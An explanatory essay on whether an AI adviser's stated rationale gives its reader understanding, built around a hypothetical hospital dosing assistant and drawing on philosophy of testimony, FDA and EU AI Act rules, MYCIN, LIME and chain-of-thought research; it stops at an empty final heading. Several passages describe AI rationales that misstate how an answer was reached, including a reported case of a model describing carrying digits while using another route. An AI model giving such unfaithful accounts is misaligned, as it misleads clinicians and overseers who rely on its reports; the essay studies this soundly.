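# Does an AI's Stated Rationale Give the Person Who Receives It Understanding?

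## Background: recommendations, rationales and understanding

AI systems that advise people often give reasons along with the advice. A recommendation is the option or answer that a system proposes to the person who makes the final decision. The stated rationale is the set of reasons the system gives for the recommendation, whether or not those reasons influenced it. Someone who reads a convincing rationale may become able to reason about the matter, or may only gain a decision and a justification for it. An observer may not be able to tell which has happened until the advice is wrong or the system is switched off.

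In a hypothetical case, an AI assistant on a hospital ward advises a doctor to halve a patient's dose of a drug, and adds that the patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly. The doctor reads both the advice and the reason, and changes the prescription.

### What the doctor may have gained

The changed prescription shows that the doctor followed the assistant's recommendation, but it is weak evidence that the doctor believed it was right. The doctor may have complied because it was late, or because the hospital makes doctors fill in a form whenever they override the assistant.

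The doctor may also know that the dose should be halved. Being told may be enough to know this if the advice is correct and the assistant is reliable, much as a traveller learns the platform number from a station clerk. Philosophers call this learning from testimony.

The doctor may also be able to repeat the reason. If a colleague asks why the dose is low, the doctor can say that the patient's kidneys are clearing the drug slowly. This answer sounds like expertise, even though a visitor who read the same screen could give it too.

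Or the doctor may understand why, which means grasping how the reason supports the conclusion well enough to use it in a new case. (Philosophers disagree about what else understanding takes.) The reason here is simple arithmetic. On a steady dose, the level of a drug in the blood settles where the body removes as much each day as it takes in. In the simplest model, that level is the daily dose divided by the clearance, the rate at which the body gets rid of the drug. If the clearance falls by half and the dose stays the same, the level doubles. Halving the dose returns it to its original level.

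Now suppose the same patient takes another drug, of which healthy kidneys remove only a fifth while the liver removes the rest. With the kidneys at half strength, total clearance drops from 1 to 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Halving this dose would leave the patient with about 56% of the intended level, which for some drugs is too little to have any effect. The memorised sentence still applies, since the patient's kidneys clear this drug more slowly than they should. A doctor who understands will ask how much of the drug leaves through the kidneys, but one who has only the sentence may well halve this dose too.

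That doctor can also say what would change the original advice. The kidneys might recover, or the blood test might turn out to be a week old. The first dose of a course might need to stay large, because it depends mainly on how much of the body the drug has to fill. Real dosing is more complicated, but even in this simplified example a person can use the reason as well as repeat it.

A doctor who understands the drug may rightly refuse the advice, so these results don't form a neat scale with compliance at the bottom. Counting how many recommendations people accept or refuse can't establish whether they understand.

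### Why the system answered, and why the answer is right

The sentence about the kidneys could explain either why the assistant gave this answer or why the answer is right. People who ask an AI system to "explain itself" often don't say which they mean.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper critical of the field that tries to make AI decisions intelligible, distinguishes two kinds of explanation in its glossary. According to the glossary, researchers in that field generally use "explanation" for an account of how a model works, not how the world works. A separate entry covers scientific explanation, which ties a prediction to causes, evidence or expert knowledge of the subject.

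Suppose the assistant gave its advice because the patient is 84, and doctors in its training records often halved doses at that age. The sentence about the kidneys might still be true, and the doctor might even learn some pharmacology from it, but it would be false as an account of why the assistant gave that advice. A faithful rationale reports what actually led the system to its recommendation. Here it would be something like "mostly the patient's age", which would teach the doctor nothing about how the drug leaves the body.

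Which account is more useful depends on what it is needed for. A hospital that suspects the assistant of mishandling elderly patients needs the faithful account. The doctor needs reasons that bear on the drug and the patient, but a faithful account can help here too. A sensible doctor who learned that the advice came mostly from the patient's age would check the kidney results. Readers go wrong when they mistake one account for the other, for instance by treating a correct statement about pharmacology as proof that the assistant had reasoned through it.

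### Reliance and automation bias

Reliance means following the AI's recommendation. Researchers measure it by behaviour, such as whether a doctor changed the dose. Trust is a feeling of confidence, which researchers can measure with a questionnaire, and a doctor may follow advice without much trust. Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation. Appropriate reliance means following correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, so researchers need to test both kinds to show it.

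Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary information. It is one possible cause of overreliance, which describes what someone did in a particular case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes two kinds of error that can follow from the bias (*2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026, transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics). Users may follow incorrect advice, which is an error of commission, or fail to act because no prompt came, which is an error of omission. The FDA adds that the bias grows when action is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information.

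On the ward, a doctor makes the first error by following the assistant's recommendation to halve the dose, although the latest blood test, open in another window, shows healthy kidneys. The doctor makes the second when the assistant gives no warning about another drug that the kidneys also clear, and the doctor doesn't think to check it. A rationale can help with the first error, at least in principle, because the doctor has something on the screen to doubt. In the second case the assistant gives no recommendation and therefore no rationale, so the only protection is what the doctor already knows.

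Appropriate reliance and understanding can each occur without the other. A doctor might learn from experience that an AI assistant is dependable on antibiotics and poor on blood thinners, and accept or reject its advice accordingly, with little idea of how the kidneys process either. This skill is useful, but it would fail on a drug outside the doctor's experience of the assistant. A specialist who understands drug clearance well may still accept a bad recommendation at the end of a long shift.

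### From printed rules to prose

Computer advice with reasons attached is older than today's AI. Rule-based expert systems, such as the 1970s medical program MYCIN, drew conclusions from rules that people had written, and could display the rules they had used. For the kidney patient, such a system might display a rule to halve the usual dose if the kidneys clear the drug and kidney function is below some threshold. Afroogh and colleagues describe early logic-based systems like these as interpretable but limited. Later systems learned from data and often predicted far better, but they relied on internal representations that people could not read.

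In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme on this "black-box" problem. Afroogh and colleagues credit the programme with bringing after-the-fact explanation methods into the mainstream. One such method, LIME, makes small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results to estimate which features mattered most. For the dose, the doctor might see a bar chart with a long bar for a kidney blood test and a shorter one for age. The chart gives no argument, so the doctor has to work out why the kidney test result would call for half the dose.

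Language models write that step out in what Afroogh and colleagues call self-explanations, which are justifications of their own outputs. These can sound like a colleague's explanation, but fluent prose isn't necessarily a faithful account. For a reader who wants to learn something, they may be a big improvement on a bar chart. Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's analysis of 34 explainable systems published between 2019 and 2021, most of which gave shallow explanations. Interactive explanations that adapted to the user contributed most to understanding, but developers used them least. Those systems came before current conversational assistants, which can at least respond to follow-up questions.

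### Rules that count on the rationale

Regulators already expect rationales to support human judgement. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that its maker intends it to let the clinician "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on the recommendation.

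The FDA recommends that developers set out in plain language the inputs, the general method or logic, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should also flag missing or unexpected values for the individual patient. Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the criterion, in the FDA's view, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. One of the agency's examples of software that passes lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in practice guidelines. One that fails suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, but the clinician cannot see which variables drove the recommendation. (The ward assistant might stumble earlier, on the third criterion, because the FDA does not count a specific treatment directive as a mere recommendation. It does not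 intend to enforce the device rules, though, where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.)

This guidance is recent and not binding. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the FDA replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026. The FDA reissued the guidance with a minor correction on 29 January, and its page *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the January 2026 guidance as final.

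The European Union's AI Act has separate provisions for the people who oversee a system and the people its decisions affect. The current wording of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to supply them so that overseers can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

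Article 14 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation using the system. These must cover the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to some Annex III systems, so the kidney patient would have no claim under it if the assistant were high-risk only as a medical device.

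The status of Article 86 is less clear. It lies outside the postponed sections, and the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the Omnibus did not change the Act's general start date of August 2026. Formally, then, the right already applies. But the article that defines "high-risk" is among those postponed. A 2025 working paper from the Council of the EU, written while the delay was still a proposal, noted that no system counts as high-risk until that article applies. It also noted that duties outside the postponed sections, such as Article 86, "may already apply". It seems doubtful that anyone can make much use of the right before December 2027.

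The legal wording in both the US and the EU requires that people be enabled to judge. The FDA mentions that developers may in some cases need usability testing, but neither the fourth criterion nor Article 14 sets a test that clinicians or overseers must pass to show that they can judge. A developer could supply everything on the FDA's list to a ward where the doctors follow the assistant's suggestions without judging them.

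### An order for the work

It is therefore up to whoever runs the ward to find out whether the doctor understands, and the order of the steps matters. The first step is to set a standard for what this doctor must be able to do. A doctor covering a single night with the assistant running may need only to follow good advice and catch bad advice. A trainee who will later prescribe in a hospital without the assistant must be able to do much more.

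Next, someone has to check whether the rationale describes how the system reached its answer and whether it is right about the drug, because there is little point in testing whether a doctor has absorbed a false reason. The hospital can then measure reliance by recording what doctors do with right and wrong recommendations. It has to test understanding separately, on new patients and with the assistant switched off.

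Even if a doctor scores well on new cases, the doctor's own reasons still need examining, since a rule of thumb picked up from the screen can give the right answer in a fair number of them. It makes sense to choose what the assistant shows, and when, only after these steps. Without them, hospitals and software firms can't tell whether a new screen left anyone better able to work out a dose, though they may be tempted to start with the screen because it is easy to redesign.

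## Decide what the recipient must be able to do

Before a hospital can test whether its doctor understands the dose, someone has to say what the doctor should be able to do. Philosophers have long disputed whether one person can give another understanding by telling them something, though nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that telling can give knowledge. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, uses "pessimists" for those who deny that telling can give understanding, and traces their view back to Plato. Their arguments are useful even to a reader who disagrees with them, because they describe the work a recipient has to do.

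### Why telling may not be enough

Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, argued in the 1980s that understanding is a matter of seeing connections. Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, quotes his example of a schoolboy who knows on good authority that certain statements prove a theorem but may still not see how they connect. Burnyeat says that seeing this is something "one can only do for oneself".

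Burnyeat also points out that a speaker can report a connection as easily as a fact, by saying that one thing is true because another is. The hearer can come to know the connection by accepting the report on trust. So when the assistant adds that the patient needs half the dose because the kidneys clear the drug slowly, the doctor may just have taken two things on trust instead of one.

Linda Zagzebski denies that anyone can give understanding to another person, except indirectly. *Testifying Understanding* (Boyd, 2017) quotes a passage in which she allows only that a good teacher can sometimes "recreate the conditions" that produce understanding and hope that the student acquires it too. The paper also quotes Duncan Pritchard's story of a father whose house has burned down because of faulty wiring. His young son asks why, and the father tells him. The boy has no idea how wiring could start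 a fire, so he can name the cause but knows little more.

The same thing happens in lectures. Gordon (2016), in *Social epistemology and the acquisition of understanding*, considers the principle that a hearer understands a subject if the speaker understands it and the hearer believes what the speaker says about it and has no reason to doubt it. Gordon thinks this principle is obviously false, although a matching principle about knowledge is plausible enough that its critics need elaborate counterexamples. As an undergraduate, she listened to a professor explain anomalous monism, Donald Davidson's theory of how mental events relate to physical ones. She trusted him completely, but she understood the theory only after going home and drawing several diagrams.

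Alison Hills explains this by arguing that understanding why something is so requires a set of abilities, and that people seldom acquire abilities from assertions alone. She points out that hardly anyone learns to swim from a textbook.

### Hills's six abilities

Boyd reproduces Hills's list, which describes a person who understands why *p*, where *q* is the reason. In the ward example, *p* is that this patient needs half the usual dose, and *q* is that the kidneys, which remove nearly all of this drug, are working at half strength.

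1. Follow someone else's explanation of why *p*. The doctor reads the assistant's rationale and sees how slow kidneys lead to a smaller dose.
2. Explain why *p* in one's own words. The doctor tells a nurse that the drug is leaving at half the usual rate, so the usual dose would build up to twice the intended level.
3. Conclude that *p*, or that *p* is probable, from the information that *q*. With only the kidney results and the facts about how the drug leaves the body, the doctor arrives at half the dose.
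4. Draw a similar but not identical conclusion from similar but not identical information. The kidneys remove 60% of another drug and the liver removes the rest. With the kidneys at half strength, clearance falls from 1 to 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the doctor prescribes 70% of the usual dose.
5. Give the right explanation, *q*, on learning that *p*. The doctor finds a reduced dose on the chart with no reason beside it, and traces it to the kidney results rather than to the patient's age.
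6. Do the same in a similar case. Another patient with healthy kidneys is on half the usual dose of a different drug. The doctor looks for something else that slows its removal, and finds a failing liver.

A recipient can show some of these abilities much more easily than others. Anyone who reads English well can agree with the assistant's sentence, and paraphrasing it fairly takes little more. A doctor who has already seen the recommendation can't show that the kidney results alone would have led them to it. Success on the changed cases is much harder to fake, because the answers aren't on the screen. Hills also emphasises this ability, saying in a passage Grimm quotes that understanding requires the ability to draw conclusions "in a new case".

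For someone who works with an AI system, at least, the list seems to be missing the ability to reject an explanation. Kareem Khalifa's account of grasping, which Boyd also quotes, makes this central. For Khalifa, a person who grasps an explanation can start from several candidates and a body of evidence, and reliably come to believe the right one. Philip Nickel requires something similar in moral matters. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, another paper by Boyd, reports Nickel's view that a person who understands a moral claim must be able to judge whether someone else who makes it is justified. A doctor with all six of Hills's abilities could probably judge explanations this way too, but a reader of rationales has to do it every day, so the standard should list it separately.

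Hills and others treat these abilities as parts of understanding, but Hazlett argues that they are consequences of it. For example, someone can predict what a climate policy would do because they understand why the climate is changing. If Hazlett is right, the pessimists' argument fails, since telling might transmit understanding without directly transmitting the abilities. Knowledge also brings an ability to draw obvious inferences, and nobody concludes that telling can't transmit knowledge. The objection is reasonable, but it makes almost no difference in the hospital. On either view, a doctor who can't manage any changed case, even when rested and paying attention, doesn't understand the dose.

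Hazlett treats the feeling of understanding in the same way. The "a-ha" feeling comes from having understood something puzzling, and it may be absent in easy cases. He also thinks people increasingly overestimate how well they understand what experts say. A doctor's report that the rationale made sense should therefore be treated as very weak evidence of understanding.

### Corkscrews and train delays

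The optimists reply that the pessimists have picked unusually hard examples. Boyd points out that plenty of understanding is easy. When a colleague explains that she left home early because of construction on the road, her listener understands why at once. Someone who has seen a video game before can understand how to play *Pong* from a single instruction to move the paddle and hit the square. In these cases, Boyd argues, making sense of the words is enough to grasp the connection. The hearer already understands the relationships that the new information fits into.

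What counts as easy also depends on the person. Boyd imagines an experienced boxer whose opponents have all been right-handed. The boxer hears that fighting a left-hander is the same except that she must counter the left instead of the right. She may need nothing more, whereas a beginner with the same advice would have to think it over or spar with a left-hander.

Grimm argues that a recipient must do some work to gain either knowledge or understanding from someone else. Telling someone that phonemes can take variant allophones, for example, gives them no knowledge if they don't have the linguist's concepts. Grimm uses a corkscrew to explain the pessimists' opposing view. If he hands it over whole, he has plainly transmitted it. If he hands it over in pieces, it's doubtful that he has, and the more assembly the recipient must do, the more doubtful it gets. Pessimists think of knowledge as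 the whole corkscrew and of understanding as the pieces.

Sometimes a recipient has to put very little together to understand something. Grimm was waiting at Paddington Station for a train to King's Cross when a voice announced that a passenger's illness had delayed it, and that a 205 bus was waiting up the stairs and to the left. He says these two sentences gave everyone on the platform an understanding of why the train was late and the know-how to reach King's Cross, and they all went up the stairs. Grimm answers the objection that this understanding is negligible by saying that a mild case of flu is still flu. The announcement let him rule out a strike, a terrorist incident and faulty equipment.

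Hazlett replies that pessimists picture telling as only a speaker asserting something and a hearer believing it, whereas people who explain things also draw comparisons, take questions and argue back. Alfred Hitchcock, for example, is said to have explained suspense by contrasting a bomb under a table that goes off, which is only a surprise, with one that doesn't. Hazlett also doubts that abilities always take practice. People taught by the chef Jacques Pépin can judge how well done a piece of meat is on their first try, by comparing it with the muscle below the thumb, which gets firmer as the thumb touches each finger in turn.

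Gordon opposes Hazlett's view but ends up close to it in practice. She denies that a speaker can simply give a hearer understanding, but she lists five ways to help the hearer reach it. A speaker can supply true beliefs, clear away false ones, point out connections, remove obstacles to the hearer's grasp, and build the abilities involved. Much of this takes questions as well as assertions. A good part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to call such a conversation testimony. A one-line rationale on a screen is much closer to the bare assertion the pessimists have in mind than to a conversation, so their worry applies to it most directly.

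### Do the easy cases reach hard subjects?

Grimm's fellow passengers already had many of the abilities on Hills's list before the announcement. They would have expected a delay if told that a driver had fallen ill, and they could have suggested likely causes if shown a stationary train. The announcement gave them only the one fact they lacked.

The optimists more or less concede this. Boyd says that an expert may only be able to lay the groundwork for a novice's understanding, and that telling presumably can't always give a person understanding that is difficult for them. Grimm concludes that transmission is usually easy when the recipient is suitably "primed", and difficult or impossible otherwise. He remarks that experts in quantum mechanics don't normally try to explain it to nine-year-olds. A pessimist could accept nearly all of that. The two camps still disagree about how to describe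 the train announcement, but they agree about what happens when an unprepared person hears a hard explanation.

In one of Grimm's cases, a poor cook follows a friend's written steps for chicken tikka masala and produces a passable version, which he couldn't have done before. Grimm is right that this is new know-how, but the cook doesn't yet understand why the recipe works. If the shop has run out of yoghurt, he won't know what to use instead, just as a doctor who has only memorised the sentence about the kidneys won't know what to do about a drug that leaves the body mostly through the liver.

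Suppose three people read that sentence on the ward. A kidney specialist, who lacked only this morning's blood result, understands the new dose immediately. A junior doctor who half remembers how to calculate clearance may need a minute to work it out on paper. A visitor learns only that the kidneys are involved. All three read the same words, so nobody can tell from the rationale alone whether it conveys understanding. This rationale works best for the reader who needed the least explaining. The hospital should therefore grade difficulty by what a particular recipient already knows, not by the topic.

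### Can a speaker give what it lacks?

So far the speaker has been someone who understands, but many people doubt that an AI system does. One argument that such a system can't pass on understanding relies on a principle that Baggio states in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*: if a person comes to understand something solely on the basis of a speaker's testimony, then the speaker must understand it. Philosophers call this a counter-closure principle. Closure principles extend knowledge from premises to conclusions, while counter-closure principles go from the conclusion, or the hearer, back to the source. If the ward assistant doesn't understand pharmacology, the principle implies that no doctor can come to understand dosing solely from what the assistant says.

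Baggio thinks such principles are false. He begins with the one about inference, which holds that a person who knows a conclusion by inferring it from a premise must know the premise. He borrows a counterexample from Ted Warfield. A man with an expensive watch reads the time as exactly 2:58 and infers that he isn't late for his meeting at 7. It is really 2:57, so his premise is false and he can't know it, but surely he knows that he isn't late. Baggio explains this by saying that if the man learned of the mistake, he could reach the same conclusion from a nearby truth, that it is about 2:58.

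He contrasts this with a man who sees his classmate Nogot driving a Ford and infers that someone in the class owns one. The belief is true, but the owner is another classmate, Havit. If the man learned that the car wasn't Nogot's, he would have no reason left for his belief.

An easy way to find out whether a doctor has more than the stated reason to rely on is to ask what they would say if that reason were wrong. Suppose the rationale recommends half the usual dose because the patient's kidneys work at 50% of normal strength, and the true figure is 48%. A doctor who hears of the error falls back on "about half" and keeps the dose. But suppose the laboratory has mixed up two samples, the kidneys are healthy, and half the dose is right only because another medicine is slowing the drug's removal. A doctor who relied on the kidney result would have no reason for the prescription, even though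 it is correct.

For testimony, the main counterexample is from Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*. Lilith, a science teacher, denies that humans are warming the planet. Her principal asks for a seminar on climate change, and she thinks it her duty to present what most scientists believe. She reads the right reports and teaches them well. Malfatti sets six conditions for understanding a theory: a person must know

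- which claims belong to it;
- how they depend on one another;
- how to reason with them;
- how to use them to make predictions;
- what the world would be like if the theory were true;
- by what mechanisms it explains what we observe.

Lilith meets them all. But she doesn't believe the theory, so Malfatti argues that she doesn't understand climate change itself. Her students trust her, believe what she says, and come to understand both the theory and climate change.

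Malfatti extends the story to answer the objection that the understanding came from the scientists and Lilith only passed it along. Lilith's sister, who studies animals in India, tells her about an unexplained boom in the rat population. Lilith works out that, according to the theory she rejects, rising heat and water shortages would have killed off the local cats. If she is right and tells her class, her students would be the first people to understand why there are so many rats.

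The story does seem to refute the principle as it stands, but Malfatti's conclusion covers only speakers who, like Lilith, properly understand the theory they are using, even if they reject it. An assistant that had merely matched the patient's age to old prescriptions, and added a plausible sentence about kidneys, might lack that understanding as well as belief. Baggio goes further and holds that a source can generate knowledge or understanding in others without having the corresponding mental states at all. He says that doubts about whether current AI systems are really intelligent only strengthen this point.

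The premise about AI is open to question too. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues write that large language models appear to have some understanding of language, and propose a framework for asking more precisely what a given system understands. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) draws on research into models' internal workings to describe a "principled" kind of understanding, which a model reaches when it stops relying on memorised facts and develops a compact circuit that connects them. It adds that models run quite different mechanisms side by side, in a way that human minds don't.

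The weakest point in the argument may be the word "solely". Malfatti mentions in a note that a hearer who already partly understands a subject can come to understand it better from a speaker who doesn't understand it, as long as what the speaker says is true. Almost any doctor who reads a rationale is in this position, because the doctor already knows physiology and may need only one more fact. So even if the counter-closure principle were true and the assistant understood nothing, the argument would rule out very little of what happens in a hospital. It would matter more for complete beginners who learn a subject only from an AI system.

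In a later paper, *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, Malfatti (2025) asks whether a chatbot could be a good teacher. In her view, understanding requires more than knowing a correct explanation, which an accurate chatbot could easily provide. It also depends on how well a person's beliefs fit together. A good teacher therefore needs what she calls epistemic empathy, the ability to see things from the pupil's position and find the assumption that is causing the trouble. She told ChatGPT 4.0 that she had seen wild flamingos at Lake Constance and added only, "Weird, right?" It suggested that the birds might have strayed while migrating, escaped from captivity, or been released on purpose. Malfatti was impressed that it had picked up on a question she hadn't asked, but she judged that its answers suited types of average user and not individuals. That version is now several generations old,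 so the result is a better guide to what to look for than to what current systems can do.

She concludes that ChatGPT can behave as if it cares about a user's understanding but cannot care, and that a teacher who does care will help more dependably. Dependability is what matters to the hospital, which can judge it from the assistant's record.

Accountability is harder to replace. Hazlett names three marks of testimony: the hearer's acceptance depends on how credible the speaker seems, the hearer may refer challenges back to the speaker, and the hearer may blame the speaker if the claim turns out to be wrong. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that nobody can hold a machine to account for the worth of its outputs, just as nobody can hold it responsible for its actions. If they are right, a doctor who answers a challenge with "the assistant said so" has referred the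 challenge to something that can't be held to account for what it said. The doctor can reasonably take some figures on trust, such as the share of a drug that leaves through the kidneys, because other people measured them and can defend them. But the doctor has to be able to defend the step from that figure to a particular patient's dose.

### A standard for the recipient

Hills's list, together with the ability to reject a bad explanation, yields five tasks. A recipient who understands can:

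- say why the recommendation is right, with the screen off and in words that a colleague could check;
- reach the recommendation from the facts of the case, without having seen it;
- work out a changed case in which the memorised reason would give the wrong answer;
- find the right reason for an unexplained decision, and reject a plausible wrong one;
- say what would overturn the recommendation, and which facts they are taking on trust.

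The stated reason also has to be true, or near enough for the decision at hand. Malfatti points out that people can understand phlogiston theory, the discarded account of burning, without understanding how anything burns. A doctor could likewise do several of these tasks flawlessly while relying on a false account of the drug. Small simplifications are acceptable, though. Catherine Elgin, whom Malfatti cites, argues that people learn something real about gases from a model whose molecules have no size. The simple arithmetic of clearance is useful in much the same way.

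How many of the five tasks to require of a recipient depends on how hard the subject is for them and on what happens if they get it wrong.

| What is at stake | Subject easy for this recipient | Subject hard for this recipient |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake is cheap, or easy to reverse | Knowing the answer is enough | Knowing the answer is enough, if the source has a good record on such questions |
| A mistake is serious, but the AI and a second person are there to check | One changed case | A changed case, a wrong reason to reject, and what would overturn the advice |
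| A mistake is serious, and the recipient will decide alone or teach others | An unaided answer and a changed case | All five tasks, on several different cases |

One changed case may be enough to test someone who knows the subject well, because they already have the related knowledge and a single question will usually reveal it. A newcomer could get one case right with a rule of thumb. The doctor covering a single night belongs in the middle row, provided there is a pharmacist to call, and the trainee who will later prescribe without the assistant belongs in the bottom row. The hospital will have to set its own pass marks, since philosophy doesn't provide any.

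In the top row, the recipient can have knowledge without understanding, which is no failing. Boyd describes testimony as a shortcut. People could often work out the answer themselves but have other things to do, as when they ask a stranger for the shortest route to the lake. Malfatti adds that laypeople are much more likely to be right with expert guidance than alone. Deferring is enough when the recipient has good grounds to think the source reliable on this kind of question, won't have to face a similar question without that source, and doesn't owe anyone the reasons. The kidney patient who goes home with instructions to take half a tablet meets all three conditions. The patient needs to know the dose and whom to ring if something seems wrong.

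Moral questions may be an exception even when the advice is excellent. Boyd discusses a case of Paulina Sliwa's in which Sam sees a child drowning and can't decide whether saving the child is worth ruining his new suit. He phones a reliable friend, who tells him to save the child, and he does. Sam now knows what he ought to do, but he doesn't grasp why, so he might have to phone again if the person in the water were a short adult or the suit were an old one. Many philosophers think an action done on this basis lacks some of its moral worth. Boyd leaves open whether pure deference is always a fault, but argues that advice can give moral understanding when it combines with what the hearer already believes. A doctor who asks the assistant whether to go on treating a dying patient, and simply does what it recommends, is in much the same position as Sam.

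## Check what the rationale is an account of

A hospital that wants its doctors to reason from the assistant's rationale should first find out how the assistant produces it. The rationale may be printed rules, an estimate made afterwards, or a language model's prose. Each is linked to the recommendation in a different way, and none is guaranteed to give a reason that a doctor could learn from.

### MYCIN and the tetracycline rule

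MYCIN advised doctors on infections such as meningitis. It worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, to the rules that could establish it. To check the conditions of those rules, it used further rules or asked the doctor a question. A doctor who wanted to know why it had asked a question could type WHY. The program looked up and printed the rule that had prompted the question and the goal that the rule served. Typing WHY again moved one step further up the chain of rules and goals.

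William Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 paper on the epistemology of such systems, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The user asks WHY three times, and MYCIN's answers move from immunosuppression to steroid treatment to a rule that counts steroids as evidence for *E. coli* and two other bacteria in a case of bacterial meningitis.

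These traces were faithful, since the program had used the rules it printed. Clancey's program GUIDON then used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students, on the theory that rules taken from experts would make sense to learners. One rule was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why this rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant, but he couldn't see why the rule was correct.

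The rule against giving tetracycline to young children exists because the drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken teeth, but MYCIN's rules didn't include that reason. Suppose a seven-year-old has a dangerous infection that only tetracycline will treat. A doctor who had only the rule would have no basis for breaking it, because they wouldn't know to weigh the child's teeth against the child's life.

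When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't, or they answered slowly and tentatively. The steps that connect a patient's young age to blackened teeth are the same every time, so an experienced doctor no longer goes through them. Even a faithful account of an expert's thinking might therefore omit what a student most needs.

Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It therefore often considered one possibility before another only because the rule for it had a lower number.

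Adding the missing reasons is hard because anyone can break a causal step into smaller ones. The tetracycline explanation soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already know, and most people already know they don't want black teeth. He describes a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a single story: an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule about alcoholism, the program printed that drinking lets organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and leaves the patient susceptible to infection. The reader still had to know how the bacteria get from the lungs to the lining of the brain.

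By 1993 Clancey had given up the idea behind GUIDON, that knowledge passes from experts to a program and from the program to students. He wrote that if he were starting again, he would challenge the students to find patients in the clinic whom MYCIN would get wrong, and to explain why.

### Approximations made afterwards

Most later systems have no readable rules to print. Afroogh and colleagues describe two ways round this. Developers can build a second, simpler model that imitates the original, or they can estimate how much each input variable contributed to the result. LIME, the method behind the bar chart of kidney results and age, does some of both. As Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, LIME and a similar method called SHAP choose a simple model by how well it predicts the complex one's behaviour close to the case in question. If *f* is the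 assistant and *g* the simple model, LIME looks for a *g* that keeps this sum small:

Σ w(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here *z* runs over slightly altered versions of the patient, and the weight *w* is larger for versions closer to the real one.

The chart depends on how far the method alters each input. If the assistant halves the dose for everyone over 80, but the method tries only ages from 82 to 86 for the 84-year-old patient, the advice never changes. Age then gets no bar on the chart, even though it is why the dose was halved. It would get one if the method also tried ages below 80.

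For images, methods such as Grad-CAM produce a heat map, which colours the areas that counted most towards the system's answer. A red patch on a chest X-ray shows a radiologist where to look, but not whether the system responded to a tumour, an old scar or a label on the film.

Afroogh and colleagues argue that these approximations can never be wholly faithful. If the simple model matched the original completely, people could read it instead, and the original would no longer be a black box. In their view, an approximation is therefore either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. That seems a little harsh, because developers can measure how well the simple model matches the original on similar cases, and a close match may be good enough for the purpose. But even an exact ranking of inputs contains no pharmacology, just as MYCIN's rule contained nothing about teeth.

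### Reasons written in prose

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language model writes its prediction and its explanation together, without any separate analysis of the model. It also found that such explanations made people more likely to follow predictions, both right and wrong. The model produces text a piece at a time, and each piece depends on what it has already written. Reasons written before the answer, called a chain of thought, can therefore influence the answer, while reasons written after it can't.

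Even when the reasons come first, the model may have reached its answer in some other way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table, adding "something near 36" to something near 60, while other parts calculated the sum. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. A child could learn to add from that description, but it leaves out the lookup table.

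Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if its steps affect the answer, its conclusion really depends on those steps, and it leaves out nothing that mattered much. They don't expect it to include every internal computation. They add that the reasoning should be sound, but concede that this isn't strictly necessary, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

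Many researchers treat these texts as faithful anyway. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, then checked the medical ones more closely. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the written reasoning were unfaithful.

Asking a model for a better rationale can make the rationale less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examined explanations in which a model edits a text just enough to change its own verdict. When the prompt told the models to pick out the evidence first, their edits became smaller and more like human ones, but reflected less accurately what had driven the models' decisions. A hospital that instructs its assistant to reason like a pharmacist may likewise get a more professional explanation without changing how the assistant reaches its decisions.

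### Change the input and see what the rationale leaves out

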